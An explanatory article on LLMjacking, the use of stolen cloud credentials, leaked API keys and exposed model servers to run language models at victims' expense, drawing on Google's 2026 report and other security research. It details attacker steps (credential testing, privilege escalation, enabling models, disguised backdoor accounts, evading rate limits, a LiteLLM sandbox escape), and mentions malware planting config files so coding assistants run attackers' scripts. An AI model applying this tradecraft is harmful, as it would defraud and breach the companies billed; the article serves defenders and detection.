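# Google's November 2026 warning about LLMjacking and AI bills of up to $1 million

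## What Google reported and how paid AI access works

LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials or unprotected servers to run large language models (LLMs) at the victim's expense. LLMs are the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies that build these models into their own products pay according to how much they use them, and the strongest models are expensive. An intruder who gets hold of a company's access can use the models or sell that use to other people, and the company is billed for it.

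*The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google published on 2 November 2026, reported how much the crime had cost some victims. It came from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers, and Mandiant, the Google business that companies call in after a break-in. Mandiant had responded to multiple such cases during the year. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transportation, and in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. In individual incidents the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the intruders' access, according to the passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reported that the cases involved several cloud and model providers, so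 the problem is not limited to Google's own cloud.

Those sums are a poor guide to what an ordinary victim loses. *Des accès à l'IA volés puis revendus*, on the small French technology site menow.fr, notes that they describe observed cases, not an average bill. The sample also favors large losses, because a firm that loses $400 to a stolen key is unlikely to hire Mandiant. None of the incidents was European, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, a Polish account of the report and of a Google press briefing in Warsaw, but the method does not depend on geography. At that briefing, Jamie Collier, a lead adviser at GTIG, said the group had seen only a handful of such incidents at the start of 2026 and was now watching a whole criminal ecosystem form.

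### How companies pay for a model

Consumers usually buy AI through a flat monthly subscription with a usage cap, so they cannot overspend by accident. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* contrasts Google's consumer plans, which work this way, with its developer services, which charge by usage.

Companies mostly reach models through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. The company's software sends text and a credential to the provider, which checks the credential, identifies the account, runs the model and returns the answer. The provider bills by the token, a small unit of text (often a word or a piece of one), and charges the account for the tokens in both the request and the answer. The invoice follows at the end of the billing period. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company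 Palo Alto Networks, points out that this delay helps the thief because the victim may learn of the theft only after someone has consumed an enormous number of tokens.

A single exchange costs almost nothing. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) lists the early 2024 prices of Claude 2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens. One request in its sample logs, for a story about a young wizard, used 16 input tokens and 300 output tokens, so it cost about seven-tenths of a cent. At that rate, running up $100,000 in a day would take more than 13 million requests. No person could type that many, but programs can send them automatically, and they can also send long documents to much more expensive models.

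A company can buy this access directly from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It can also buy it through a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which rents out computers and storage and offers models on the same account. An intruder with sufficient rights in a cloud account can switch on services that the owner never asked for, so even a company that does not use AI can run up an AI bill. Sugue notes that in several of Mandiant's cases the victim had not activated any LLM service before the break-in.

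Several kinds of secret open such an account:

- An **API key** is a secret string that a program sends with each request and that tells the provider which account to bill. As far as the provider can tell, whoever sends the key is the customer.
- A **service account** is a cloud identity that belongs to a program and not to a person. It can have keys of its own. Since no human logs in, there is no human to confirm the login on a phone.
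- A **session token** is a credential that a service issues after login, to keep the user signed in. (It has nothing to do with the tokens on the bill.) A thief who copies one inherits a login that is already complete, so the password and the second factor no longer stand in the way.

"Cloud credential" is the broader term for any secret that proves an identity to a cloud platform. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), these credentials were the most common way for attackers to get in.

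A quota caps the number of requests or tokens an account may use in a given time, such as a minute or a day. Because it limits the rate of use and not spending, an account that runs constantly just under its quota can still run up a very large bill. Quotas do slow extreme use. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a May 2026 case, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests through a hijacked cloud account in two minutes before throttling slowed the traffic. A budget alert tells the customer when spending has passed a threshold they chose, but it does not stop the spending.

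### A key compared with a payment card

Marc David, a security engineer, advises companies to treat AI API keys like credit cards (David (2026), in *LLMjacking*). The two are fairly similar. The security researcher Joe Leon, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), says that an attacker with a valid key can charge LLM use to the owner's account. Card thieves often test a number with a tiny purchase before using it in earnest, and at least one group in Google's report tested stolen keys the same way, with requests too small to set off an alarm. Stolen cards and stolen keys are also both sold by wholesalers. menow.fr observes that a company's forgotten technical account now has commercial value for a fraudster, apart from any data behind it, because it serves as an indirect means of payment.

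A cloud account may not have the protections of a credit card, which has a credit limit and a bank that may decline a wildly unusual purchase and call the holder. In the Tom's Hardware story, the developer whose stolen key ran up the bill complained that the account's spending had jumped to hundreds of times its normal level without being frozen for review. A Google representative first said the charges would probably stand.

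Stolen card spending also usually stands out on the statement, as a charge from a shop the holder never visited. An LLMjacking invoice comes from the company's usual supplier, in the usual format, for a service the company may well buy. PYMNTS's *The CFO's Guide to LLMjacking* describes the result as a fraud that arrives as a legitimate cloud bill, and argues that ordinary accounting controls were not built for expenses that pile up at machine speed. Those controls are designed to catch false suppliers and padded invoices, but in this case the supplier is real and did provide the service it billed for, though to someone else.

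Losing a credential is worse than losing a card for two more reasons. Allan Juma, an engineer at the security company ESET, warns in ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* that an attacker with valid cloud credentials can also take source code and sensitive data. A key can also become able to run up charges after its owner has stopped thinking about it. The Hacker News reported that the security firm Truffle Security found nearly 3,000 Google keys in the public code of websites, where they ran harmless services such as embedded maps. Google had long treated such keys as mere project identifiers, but they also worked for its Gemini models once someone had enabled the Gemini service on the same project.

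### The first documented case

The cloud-security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024, modeling it on cryptojacking (secretly using someone else's computers to mine cryptocurrency) and proxyjacking (secretly using someone else's internet connection). Google spells it "LLMJacking", Unit 42 calls a closely related practice "AI token jacking", and CrowdStrike uses a separate term, Cost Harvesting, for inflating the bill to hurt the victim.

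In the case Brucato described for Sysdig, attackers broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a popular toolkit for building websites, through a flaw catalogued in 2021. They found cloud credentials there, used them to enter the cloud account, and tried to reach the Claude models that the cloud provider hosted. The tool behind the attempt made the case new. Sysdig's researchers traced it to a script that checked credentials against ten AI services: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure, ElevenLabs, Google's MakerSuite and Vertex AI, Mistral, OpenAI and OpenRouter. During these checks, the script established only what each credential could do and what quotas applied, without sending the models any real questions.

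That looks like taking inventory, and Brucato interpreted it that way. The researchers also found traces of a reverse proxy, software that stands between many users and a pool of accounts. It would let the attackers sell access without revealing the credentials to buyers. Brucato allowed that the attackers might have wanted to extract training data from the models. The cases Google has since described fit the resale explanation much better.

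The case is remembered for Brucato's calculation that an attacker could run up $46,000 in charges a day. At the time, the starting quota for Claude 2 on Amazon's service was 500,000 tokens a minute. At $0.016 per thousand tokens, the midpoint between the input and output prices, an attacker using the full quota would run up $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Doing this in four of Amazon's regions at once would bring the daily total to $46,080.

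This estimate is a worst case, not any victim's actual loss. It assumes that the attacker hits the quota every minute of the day in all four regions, with equal amounts of input and output. The same calculation gives about $23,000 with only input and about $69,000 with only output. The estimate is still a reasonable measure of how much harm the account's own limits would permit. Brucato added that the harm goes beyond the bill, because an attacker who uses up the quota locks the rightful owner out of the models.

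Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the company's estimate of the possible cost to over $100,000 a day if an attacker used Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model. The researchers had also counted more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's service by attackers over several months. About 61,000 of them came within three hours on 11 July 2024, after long stretches with only hundreds a day.

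The figure of $100,000 a day had been in print since September 2024 as an estimate, calculated by multiplying prices by the amount of model use an attacker might reach. The new evidence in Google's report is that Mandiant found charges of that size on the accounts of actual companies.

### How it differs from cryptojacking

Collier calls LLMjacking the new cryptocurrency mining, and Sysdig uses nearly the same phrase. In both crimes the attacker makes money from a break-in without having to sell stolen data or extort anyone, and the victim pays for the computing. The two are most alike when intruders install their own models on a victim's servers, because the victim then pays for machines rather than tokens, as in mining. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told the Financial Times that criminal and state-linked groups do this too, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of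 the interview.

Google emphasises how quickly a stolen key can run up charges. Cryptojacking uses resources gradually, while LLMjacking can produce a large spike in charges within hours. A mining program can only cost as much as the computers it runs on, but an API key draws on the provider's data centres, where the quota is the main limit unless the customer has set a spending cap. Mining bills can also rise quickly if the intruder can rent new machines on the victim's cloud account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* appears to exaggerate the speed of LLMjacking, with costs reaching "six digits in six minutes", while Google's own wording is a "matter of hours".

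Resale value is probably the more important difference. A miner receives coins at the day's market price, and they are usually worth much less than the electricity and hardware used to mine them. Access to a leading model has a published retail price, and many people would like to pay less. A thief can undercut that price and still keep nearly all the revenue, since somebody else pays for the usage. Google found services reselling access this way, which it calls LLM mixers; one of them, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use. Demand for AI accounts also seems to be rising. Infor.pl cites a September 2026 GTIG report that found their average prices on underground forums had more than doubled during the year.

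Cryptomining leaves a foreign program running on the victim's machines, where security software can find it. Someone who uses a stolen API key from elsewhere need not leave anything on those machines, because the model runs on the provider's systems, and the requests look like the customer's own. OpsMatters' *What Is LLMjacking?* (2026), which introduces a video about Sysdig's research, reports that AI workloads blend into normal traffic and can be harder to spot than older forms of resource theft. However, heavy use can be visible. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, told IT Brew that a modest user might go unseen, but an attacker who consumes two billion tokens a day may show up as a spike in the usage figures (IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*).

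Many companies do not yet know what their normal AI use looks like, so a spike does not stand out. LB.ua reports that Hultquist thinks this is the best time for hackers to get into corporate accounts and servers unnoticed, because businesses are only now working out how much AI they will use. If a firm's legitimate use triples every few months, a thief's use can look like growth. Juma lists other warning signs, such as a login from a country where the company has no staff. Juma also says cloud platforms warn of unusual spending only if the customer has set up alerts.

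### Google's forecast

GTIG expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking because mixers let a thief turn access into cash quickly and at a high margin, while the victim pays the costs. The argument is sound, but it depends on the gap between what models cost and what buyers will pay a criminal for them, so a steep fall in model prices would weaken it. Google may also have a commercial interest in the prediction, since it sells both cloud services and the help that victims need afterwards, though Sysdig and CrowdStrike, competitors with their own data, report the same shift.

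The forecast describes a trend toward LLMjacking, which has not yet displaced cryptomining. Juma still calls LLMjacking niche and says there is little hard data on it in South Africa, while naming the country's banks and telecoms companies as primary targets. CrowdStrike counted a 171% rise in financially motivated attacks by criminals familiar with cloud systems in the year to June 2026, and Business Standard lists cryptomining among their aims, alongside credential theft and LLM abuse. An intruder can switch between cryptomining and LLMjacking from one day to the next using the same stolen credential.

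GTIG expects criminals to improve their automated searches for exposed credentials as companies move to more expensive models and to agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. It also expects them to target flaws in AI gateways, the software that receives a company's requests and routes them to different models.

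## How attackers obtain the credentials

Google reports that stolen or exposed cloud credentials were the most common way in, ahead of AI API keys that developers had left in public code. Infosecurity Magazine lists the types Google found: cloud account keys, service account keys, session tokens and GitHub personal access tokens. (GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code, and a personal access token lets a program act there on a developer's behalf.)

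The prominence of cloud credentials fits Google's wider experience. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that identity compromise, which includes the theft of logins and keys, was behind 83% of the compromises it studied in the second half of 2025. That figure covers all kinds of cloud break-ins, not just LLMjacking. Cloud credentials are also more useful to steal than AI API keys. An API key works for one provider's models, while a cloud credential with broad rights lets its holder turn on AI services, create more keys and read the company's data.

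### Keys in public code

The quickest way to give a program its API key is to paste the key into the code or a nearby settings file. If the developer later uploads the project to a public GitHub repository, the key is uploaded too. Deleting the line afterwards does not help much, because earlier versions of the file remain in the repository's history.

In Google's report, the group that tested stolen keys with tiny requests had collected them from GitHub. Anyone who has such a key can use the models until the owner revokes it or the account reaches its limit, if it has one. Unit 42 explains that many providers do not limit an account's token use, because they do not want to interrupt customers whose needs are hard to predict.

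A key's owner has little time to notice a leak. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which the company leaked Amazon cloud keys and recorded every attempt to use them. The first attempt came after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes in the fastest case. The delay presumably depends on where a key leaks, since attackers search some sites far more closely than others.

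Attackers can also enter a cloud account indirectly, using a leaked credential for another service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, describes an attacker who entered a company's Google Cloud environment with an exposed GitHub personal access token. The attacker then switched on Google's enterprise AI service. A developer had exposed the token by mistake, according to ITmedia's Japanese account of the findings, *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. Code hosting and cloud accounts are often connected because private code may contain cloud credentials and many companies let GitHub deploy their software to the cloud automatically.

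### Google keys that gained access to Gemini

The Google keys that Truffle Security found in websites were public because Google had told developers that publishing them was safe. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* traces how that advice became unsafe. For years, Google used the same format of API key for services such as Maps and Firebase, its toolkit for building apps. Google told Maps developers to paste the key into a web page, where any visitor can read it. Firebase's security checklist stated that API keys were not secrets.

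Then Google made its Gemini models available through the same system. Suppose a developer put a Maps key on the company's website three years ago, and last month a colleague enabled the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project for a prototype. The old Maps key could then also work for Gemini. Google showed no confirmation dialog and sent no email. New keys also worked by default for every service enabled in the project. The console did warn about unauthorised use, and developers could restrict a key to Maps.

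Leon estimates that a thief who copied such a key from the page could run up thousands of dollars a day in charges. The thief could also read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini, or use up the quota so that the owner's Gemini services stopped working.

Truffle Security found the 2,863 keys by searching the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and the researchers confirmed that it now worked for Gemini. The count includes keys that a thief could have used, whether or not one did. It probably understates exposure, since Common Crawl holds only part of the web.

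Truffle Security reported the flaw to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites on 1 December, Google reclassified the report as a bug the next day and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December it had begun to block the exposed keys from Gemini. Truffle Security published its findings on 26 February 2026, according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising. Leon had still not seen a finished fix for the root cause by then.

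Google has published three planned changes. Keys that developers create in AI Studio, its site for building with Gemini, will work only for Gemini by default. Google will also block leaked keys from Gemini by default when it discovers them, and it plans to notify their owners. Leon wanted Google to audit all the older keys too, but conceded that this would be a monumental task.

PPC Land blames Google for changing the rules without telling anyone. Customers could have restricted their keys, so they bear some responsibility, but Leon's argument is stronger because a developer who followed the official instructions had published a key that was harmless at the time, and Google's own engineers did the same. The software developer Simon Willison also thought it very easy to enable Gemini billing by accident on a key that was already public (Willison, 2026). Some Reddit users suspected that this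 flaw led to the $82,314 bill of the developers in the Tom's Hardware story, but that is a guess.

### Service account keys and the UNC6993 case

Unlike the Google keys on those web pages, service account keys were always meant to be secret. A service account key is usually a small file that often stays valid until someone revokes it, and whoever has the file can do anything the program is allowed to do. The usual mistakes are to give the account more rights than its job requires, or to keep the file where outsiders can reach it.

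UNC6993 is a group that Google tracks under a provisional label ("UNC" stands for "uncategorised"). According to David, it got into a victim's cloud through a misconfigured service account key and then granted itself access to an AI API. The key must therefore have let the group change permissions, or led to an account that could, although few programs need that ability. Once UNC6993 had API keys for the models, it tried to create more keys and enable the related services in the victim's cloud projects. Google, as quoted by TechRadar, says this quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges.

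UNC6993 also tricked people into handing over credentials. It ran a web page that posed as a portal for joining a group of LLM users. To join, visitors had to paste in data from the real AI service, which included an active session token, according to Help Net Security. A block of technical data looks much less dangerous to share than a password, and few users would recognise it as the equivalent of a login.

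The trick worked even on accounts with multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. UNC6993's victims had already passed both checks when they pasted in their session tokens, and the group used the tokens to continue their sessions.

### Stolen sessions and password-stealing malware

A thief can also take a session token without any help from its owner. In June 2026 a Singapore logistics group found access keys, service accounts and an unusually large virtual machine in its cloud that nobody there had requested. Blackpanda, the incident-response company that investigated, concluded that an intruder had been preparing to run AI on the group's account. The intruder had acted under an employee's identity, but the logs contained no matching sign-in, password entry or multifactor prompt. Blackpanda took this as proof that the intruder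 had reused a live session, which a password reset alone would not have ended.

A seller had offered the stolen credential on a criminal marketplace a month earlier, and nobody at the company knew. Blackpanda believes that malware on a device outside the company's control stole the credential, but could not confirm this because the company had wiped and rebuilt the employee's laptop before anyone examined it. The case study also advertises Blackpanda's subscription service, but it gives enough evidence to make the claim of a stolen session convincing and labels its guesses as such.

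The suspected malware was an infostealer, a program that copies passwords, session tokens and other secrets from an infected computer and sends them to its operator. People often install one unknowingly with pirated software or a fake installer. The identity company Okta found a Windows computer in Israel whose owner had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV. The copy contained an infostealer called Remus, which stole data including the owner's ChatGPT session.

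Criminals sell such data in bulk and give some of it away to attract subscribers. Okta examined one free batch, released on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026, with data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Its conclusion that most of the machines had yielded AI-related session tokens depends on counting every Google login, which it found on 4,144 machines and which also covers email and Google's other services. The Anthropic numbers are a better guide. Okta found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 machines, about 7% of the machines in the batch, and 164 of the tokens had not yet expired. Even those might not all have worked, since a service can end a session early or refuse a connection from an unfamiliar address.

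Working API keys were much rarer. The batch contained 24 of them, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, or roughly one for every 245 machines. But infostealers operate on a very large scale, and at the same rate, a million infected machines would yield about 4,000 working keys.

### The files of coding assistants

Infostealers may yield more credentials as their targets expand. Google reported in September 2026 that some operators now target the configuration files of AI coding assistants as well as browser data. These files may contain API keys in plain text, along with settings that determine which model receives a request (Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). ITmedia names two of the programs involved, LUMMAC.V2 and ACRSTEALER.

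A coding assistant calls a model many times an hour, so it stores a credential in these files on the developer's computer to avoid requiring a login for every session. In *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, Rubín examined the collection rules of recent infostealers for Gen, the company behind Norton and Avast antivirus. One infostealer, Remus, collects data from Claude, Cursor and OpenCode, and another, Amatera, collects it from Cline and Continue. Over three months, Gen detected the two programs on the computers of tens of thousands of its users, though these detections were not necessarily successful infections.

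Adding a new assistant to the list takes little effort. Many infostealers are controlled by a remote server that specifies which folders and files to copy. Once an operator learns where an assistant keeps its data, a single update can make already infected computers send those files too. Rubín stresses that this involves no flaw in the AI model or the assistant. The malware is already on the machine and copies valuable data from a predictable location.

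A stolen file may give a thief access to more than an AI account. Assistants can connect to other tools, such as databases, cloud services and code repositories, and some store the credentials for those connections in the same place. Their saved conversations can also include keys that a developer pasted in while trying to fix a problem. Some of this will be useless to the thief, because many session tokens expire quickly and some products keep their secrets in the operating system's protected storage.

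### Poisoned software packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made code downloaded from public registries. Two of the largest registries are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. An attacker who takes over a package author's account can publish a new version containing malware, which victims then install, often through an automatic update. The malware runs with the permissions of whoever installed it. That may be a developer or a build server, which assembles a company's software and often holds cloud credentials so that it can release the software.

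Google linked large attacks of this kind to a group it calls UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP. The group used PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, a registry of prepackaged software, to steal credentials and private data that it could sell or use for extortion. Mitchell reports that it also adapted its malware to coding assistants by planting configuration files that led an assistant to run the attackers' scripts. An assistant that is allowed to run commands therefore gives the malware another way to start. Google warned that the rapid adoption of such tools has significantly expanded the risks in the software supply chain, Coker (2026) reports in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

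Attackers have also begun to use AI to gather credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an intruder who broke into one organisation's cloud and used an AI coding chatbot there to plan, build and run a campaign against others. The campaign collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours. GTIG also found a server on which attackers were sorting and testing more than 23,800 stolen secrets of all kinds, including API keys for cloud and AI services. GTIG said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

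### Model servers open to the internet

Some attackers don't need a stolen credential. They look for exposed endpoints, which are addresses where a model accepts requests from anyone on the internet. Endpoints are exposed mainly when a company runs a model on its own servers and has to control access itself. Some software for running models accepts requests without a credential by default, which is reasonable on a developer's laptop. But if someone installs it on a cloud server and leaves the server open to the internet, anyone who finds the address can use the model. As with cryptojacking, the capacity of the hardware limits how much the company can lose.

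Customer-support chatbots are open to the public by design, and some people use them for unrelated work such as writing code. Google regards this as low-level theft and says LLMjackers bypass the chatbot to reach the model behind it.

An exposed AI gateway can cost its owner much more than an exposed model, because a gateway may hold the company's keys to several providers. An outsider who can send requests through it can run up charges with all of them without seeing a key. Attackers can also exploit flaws in the gateway software. In one of Google's cases, an intruder used a vulnerability in the AI gateway LiteLLM to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials.

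## How attackers turn a credential into running models

A thief with a stolen API key can check that it is live and start sending requests at once. A cloud credential usually takes more work, because the account behind it may lack permission to use AI models, or the models may be switched off. Most of the steps an intruder takes to get around this leave entries in the account's audit log, which records who did what and when. A victim who reads the log therefore has several chances to notice the intruder before the large charges begin.

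CrowdStrike's case from May 2026 includes most of these steps. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who had gained control of a cloud identity with a long-term access key, a credential that normally stays valid until someone revokes it. The attacker wanted to use a cloud service that offers AI models from several developers.

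### Testing the credential

Stolen credentials can stop working, so a thief first needs to check whether one still works. The test requests in Google's report limited the model's answer to a single token, according to Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients*. At Claude 2's early 2024 prices, a thousand such tests with ten-token questions would have cost about ten cents.

Each test leaves a line in the usage records. A one-token answer is a little unusual, but some legitimate programs also request one-word answers, for example to sort email into spam and not spam. The software that sent the request can be a better clue. When Entro Security deliberately leaked its Amazon keys, most attempts to use them came from automated tools, many of which identified themselves in the logs as Python programs. Entro could be sure these were intruders because nobody had a legitimate reason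 to use the keys, but on a real company's account, the company's own software may use the same Python tools.

### Finding out what it permits

The attacker in the May case checked the compromised account and tested its permissions before trying to use any models. The intruders Google described often searched more widely. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), they looked through several cloud regions (groups of data centres, each in one part of the world) to find out which services were available and which policies controlled access to them. Searching several regions makes sense for a thief because each can have its own quota, as Brucato assumed when calculating the cost of using four at once.

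The intruders also copied private code to search it for passwords and keys, and scanned access logs for credentials to the company's other cloud environments. Help Net Security describes one intrusion in which the attacker searched a data warehouse for administrator passwords and columns of sensitive data, and carried out storage operations associated with data theft. A company that finds unexplained AI charges may also have lost credentials or data.

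An intruder caught at this stage has run up hardly any charges. A service account usually does the same few things every day. If one that has only ever saved backups starts listing databases in regions where the company has no business, the audit log should show it, along with any requests the platform refused. But security and inventory tools send similar requests all the time, so someone has to know which accounts normally do this.

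### Gaining wider permissions

When the attacker CrowdStrike described first tried to reach the models, the cloud service blocked the attempt. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials and wider permissions. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that the compromised identity ended up with administrator privileges, which generally allow changes to almost anything in the account.

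Google's cases show one way to make such a jump. Cloud platforms let one account issue short-lived credentials for another, so that programs do not have to store permanent keys. This is good practice, but if a company lets a minor service account issue credentials for a powerful one, anyone who steals the minor account's key can act as the powerful account. The Hacker News reports that intruders did this and then took passwords and API keys from secret managers, the services companies use to store them.

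Other intruders took over employees' cloud identities and used them to generate new access keys, which let them avoid multifactor authentication.

The victim could see these changes too: a new key, an unusual request for another account's credentials, or a sudden increase in an account's rights. Administrators do all of these things legitimately, so the order of events is more revealing. If the platform refuses an account's request, the account gains new permissions, and the same request then succeeds, it is worth calling the account's owner. Shivam reports a similar point from CrowdStrike, that individual requests can look legitimate while their speed, frequency and context reveal the attack.

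### Switching on the models

In the May case, the attacker had administrator privileges but still had to submit a form about intended use before the cloud provider would unlock the models. SiliconANGLE says the attacker submitted it. The form did not keep out someone who already controlled the customer's account, but it did create another record that the company could have noticed, since it described plans for an AI project that nobody there had started.

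In several incidents Mandiant investigated, the attackers used stolen access keys to turn on AI services that were off when they broke in. David names Google's Gemini API and Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, among the services that intruders activated. One attacker signed victims' accounts up for pay-as-you-go agreements and chose premium models, according to a passage from Google's report quoted by TechRadar.

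A company that uses no AI can become a victim this way. It already has payment set up with the cloud provider, so when an intruder turns on a model, the provider sees an existing customer buying another product. The intruder still needs a stolen credential with sufficient rights, or one that leads to an account with those rights. The company can also set its cloud policies to forbid all AI services.

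Such a company may be badly prepared, because nobody there has thought about AI budgets or expects an AI invoice. Its one advantage over a heavy user of AI is that any model use is suspicious. Google advises organisations to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident, Sugue reports. An alert also has to reach someone quickly, since an email left unread over a weekend would be of little use.

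In 2024, CyberInsider described Sysdig research in which intruders had moved from using models the victim had already activated to activating models themselves with stolen cloud credentials. Google's report adds cases that Mandiant investigated, but it mentions only "several incidents" without giving the total, so the share of victims whose AI services were off before the break-in is unknown.

### Creating accounts to keep access

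A company that discovers a stolen key will revoke it, so some intruders create their own accounts inside the victim's cloud. In one of Google's cases, intruders disguised such a backdoor account as an internal billing optimisation tool, Help Net Security reports. The disguise was plausible because many companies use software to keep their cloud costs down, and an administrator would expect it to read usage and billing data.

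ITmedia gives another example from the intrusion Google described in September, in which the attacker was building an AI system on the victim's cloud. The attacker created a service account with broad editing rights and exported its key, so they could get back in even if the company revoked the GitHub token they had first used.

The audit log normally records when an account was created and which identity created it. Those details are more useful than the account's name, which the intruder can choose. If a "billing tool" account was created by the identity of a program that had never created an account before, an intruder probably made it. A victim also has to look for everything the stolen identity created, and for whatever those new accounts created in turn. If it revokes only the credential it first noticed, the charges may start again.

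### Sending requests at scale

Once the attacker CrowdStrike describes had access to the models, the compromised account sent nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. Throttling, the provider's automatic slowing of excessive traffic, then limited further activity. CrowdStrike (2026) calls the burst an "initial two-minute flood", which suggests that the attacker kept sending requests afterwards at a lower rate.

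Many of the requests appeared to come from customers whose traffic the attacker was routing through the account. Shivam writes that they varied in input and output size and went to several models in several regions. A company's own application would more often send similar requests to one or two models. The attacker also sent small health-check requests to see whether the service was still available. So much traffic arrived in the first two minutes that the attacker seems to have already had customers, or at least a system ready to serve them, before the models became available.

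CrowdStrike describes the campaign's financial and operational impact as large-scale, but Shivam notes that its report gives no final bill. As a rough guide, if every request had cost about 0.7 cents, like the story about the young wizard in Brucato's logs, the burst would have cost just under $1,500. The true figure could be lower if many requests failed, or much higher if the customers were sending long documents to expensive models. The throttling came early enough to limit the bill, since at the estimated price, every two more minutes at the same rate would have added nearly $1,500.

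Throttling can also slow or stop the company's own applications. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) counts this disruption among the harms of LLMjacking, even when the attacker takes no conventional company data. Some victims may first notice the attack when a customer-service assistant stops answering.

TechRadar reports that one attacker in Google's cases kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around rate limits. A limit on each account therefore cannot cap a company's total use unless the company also limits the whole project or organisation. The same attacker checked the cloud provider's billing pages to see how much the victim owed. Other possible warning signs are thus an unfamiliar account reading billing data and a series of short-lived accounts.

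The traces are much easier to see at this stage. Shivam lists sudden increases in requests, unusual models, unfamiliar regions and activity outside normal business hours. Juma tells ITWeb that a flurry of new computing activity is another sign. That would fit an intruder who rents machines to run models as well as one who uses models billed by the token. By then the victim is already paying and can only limit the loss.

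### AI gateways and the LiteLLM flaw

An AI gateway can spare an attacker much of this work. Its models are already active, its provider keys already work, and heavy traffic through it is normal. A company typically gives each team or application its own key to the gateway, often with a spending limit. An attacker with one of these keys can use up that team's allowance, while one with administrator access can also create more keys and raise the limits.

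The provider may have no reason to suspect anything, because requests through a hijacked gateway carry the customer's usual address and key. The customer has to check the gateway's records for new keys, changed limits or a team whose use has suddenly grown.

The intruder in Google's LiteLLM case exploited a flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-40217. LiteLLM lets companies write their own checks on requests and answers, for example to stop staff from sending personal data to a model. It has a function for testing this code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that should keep the code away from the rest of the gateway. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) explains that an attacker could escape from the sandbox and run any code inside the gateway process, which had full administrative rights within its container in the standard Docker installation. An attacker with that much control could probably also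 copy the provider keys and use them elsewhere, even after the gateway was repaired, so the company would have to replace the keys as well.

Sources conflict on who could exploit the flaw. Google says the intruder turned ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. But according to the advisory text GitLab publishes, which cites a notice from LiteLLM's developer, BerriAI, an attacker needs an administrator credential to reach the vulnerable function in default configurations. An attacker who already has one does not need to turn an ordinary key into another. *NIXPKGS-2026-1056*, an entry in the Nixpkgs security tracker, which covers packages for the NixOS operating system, fits Google's account better because it lists the flaw as requiring only low privileges. It rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

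The victim may have changed the default settings so that ordinary keys could reach the function. The intruder may also have used a second flaw. OSV (2026), a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, describes another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-35029, in which a different function did not check for administrator rights and let attackers take over privileged accounts. BerriAI fixed it in version 1.83.0. An intruder could have used it to become an administrator and then exploited the sandbox flaw, but this is conjecture. David notes that Google did not say which LiteLLM versions the sandbox flaw affected, so we cannot use the version to check this.

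BerriAI fixed CVE-2026-40217 by replacing its own sandbox with RestrictedPython, an existing tool for limiting what Python code can do. Databases differ slightly on which release was the first safe one. The software-security company Mend, in *CVE-2026-40217* (2026), lists versions from 1.81.8 up to but not including 1.83.10 as vulnerable. OSV lists 1.83.11 as the fixed version, but also links to 1.83.10-stable as the patched one. Version 1.83.11 or later is the safer choice because both databases count it as fixed.

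Mend dates the flaw's publication to 10 April 2026, and GitLab's entry of 11 May linked to the patched release. Companies therefore had a fix nearly six months before Google's report, though the case Google described may have happened before the fix was available.

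## How a bill reaches $1 million and how common such losses are

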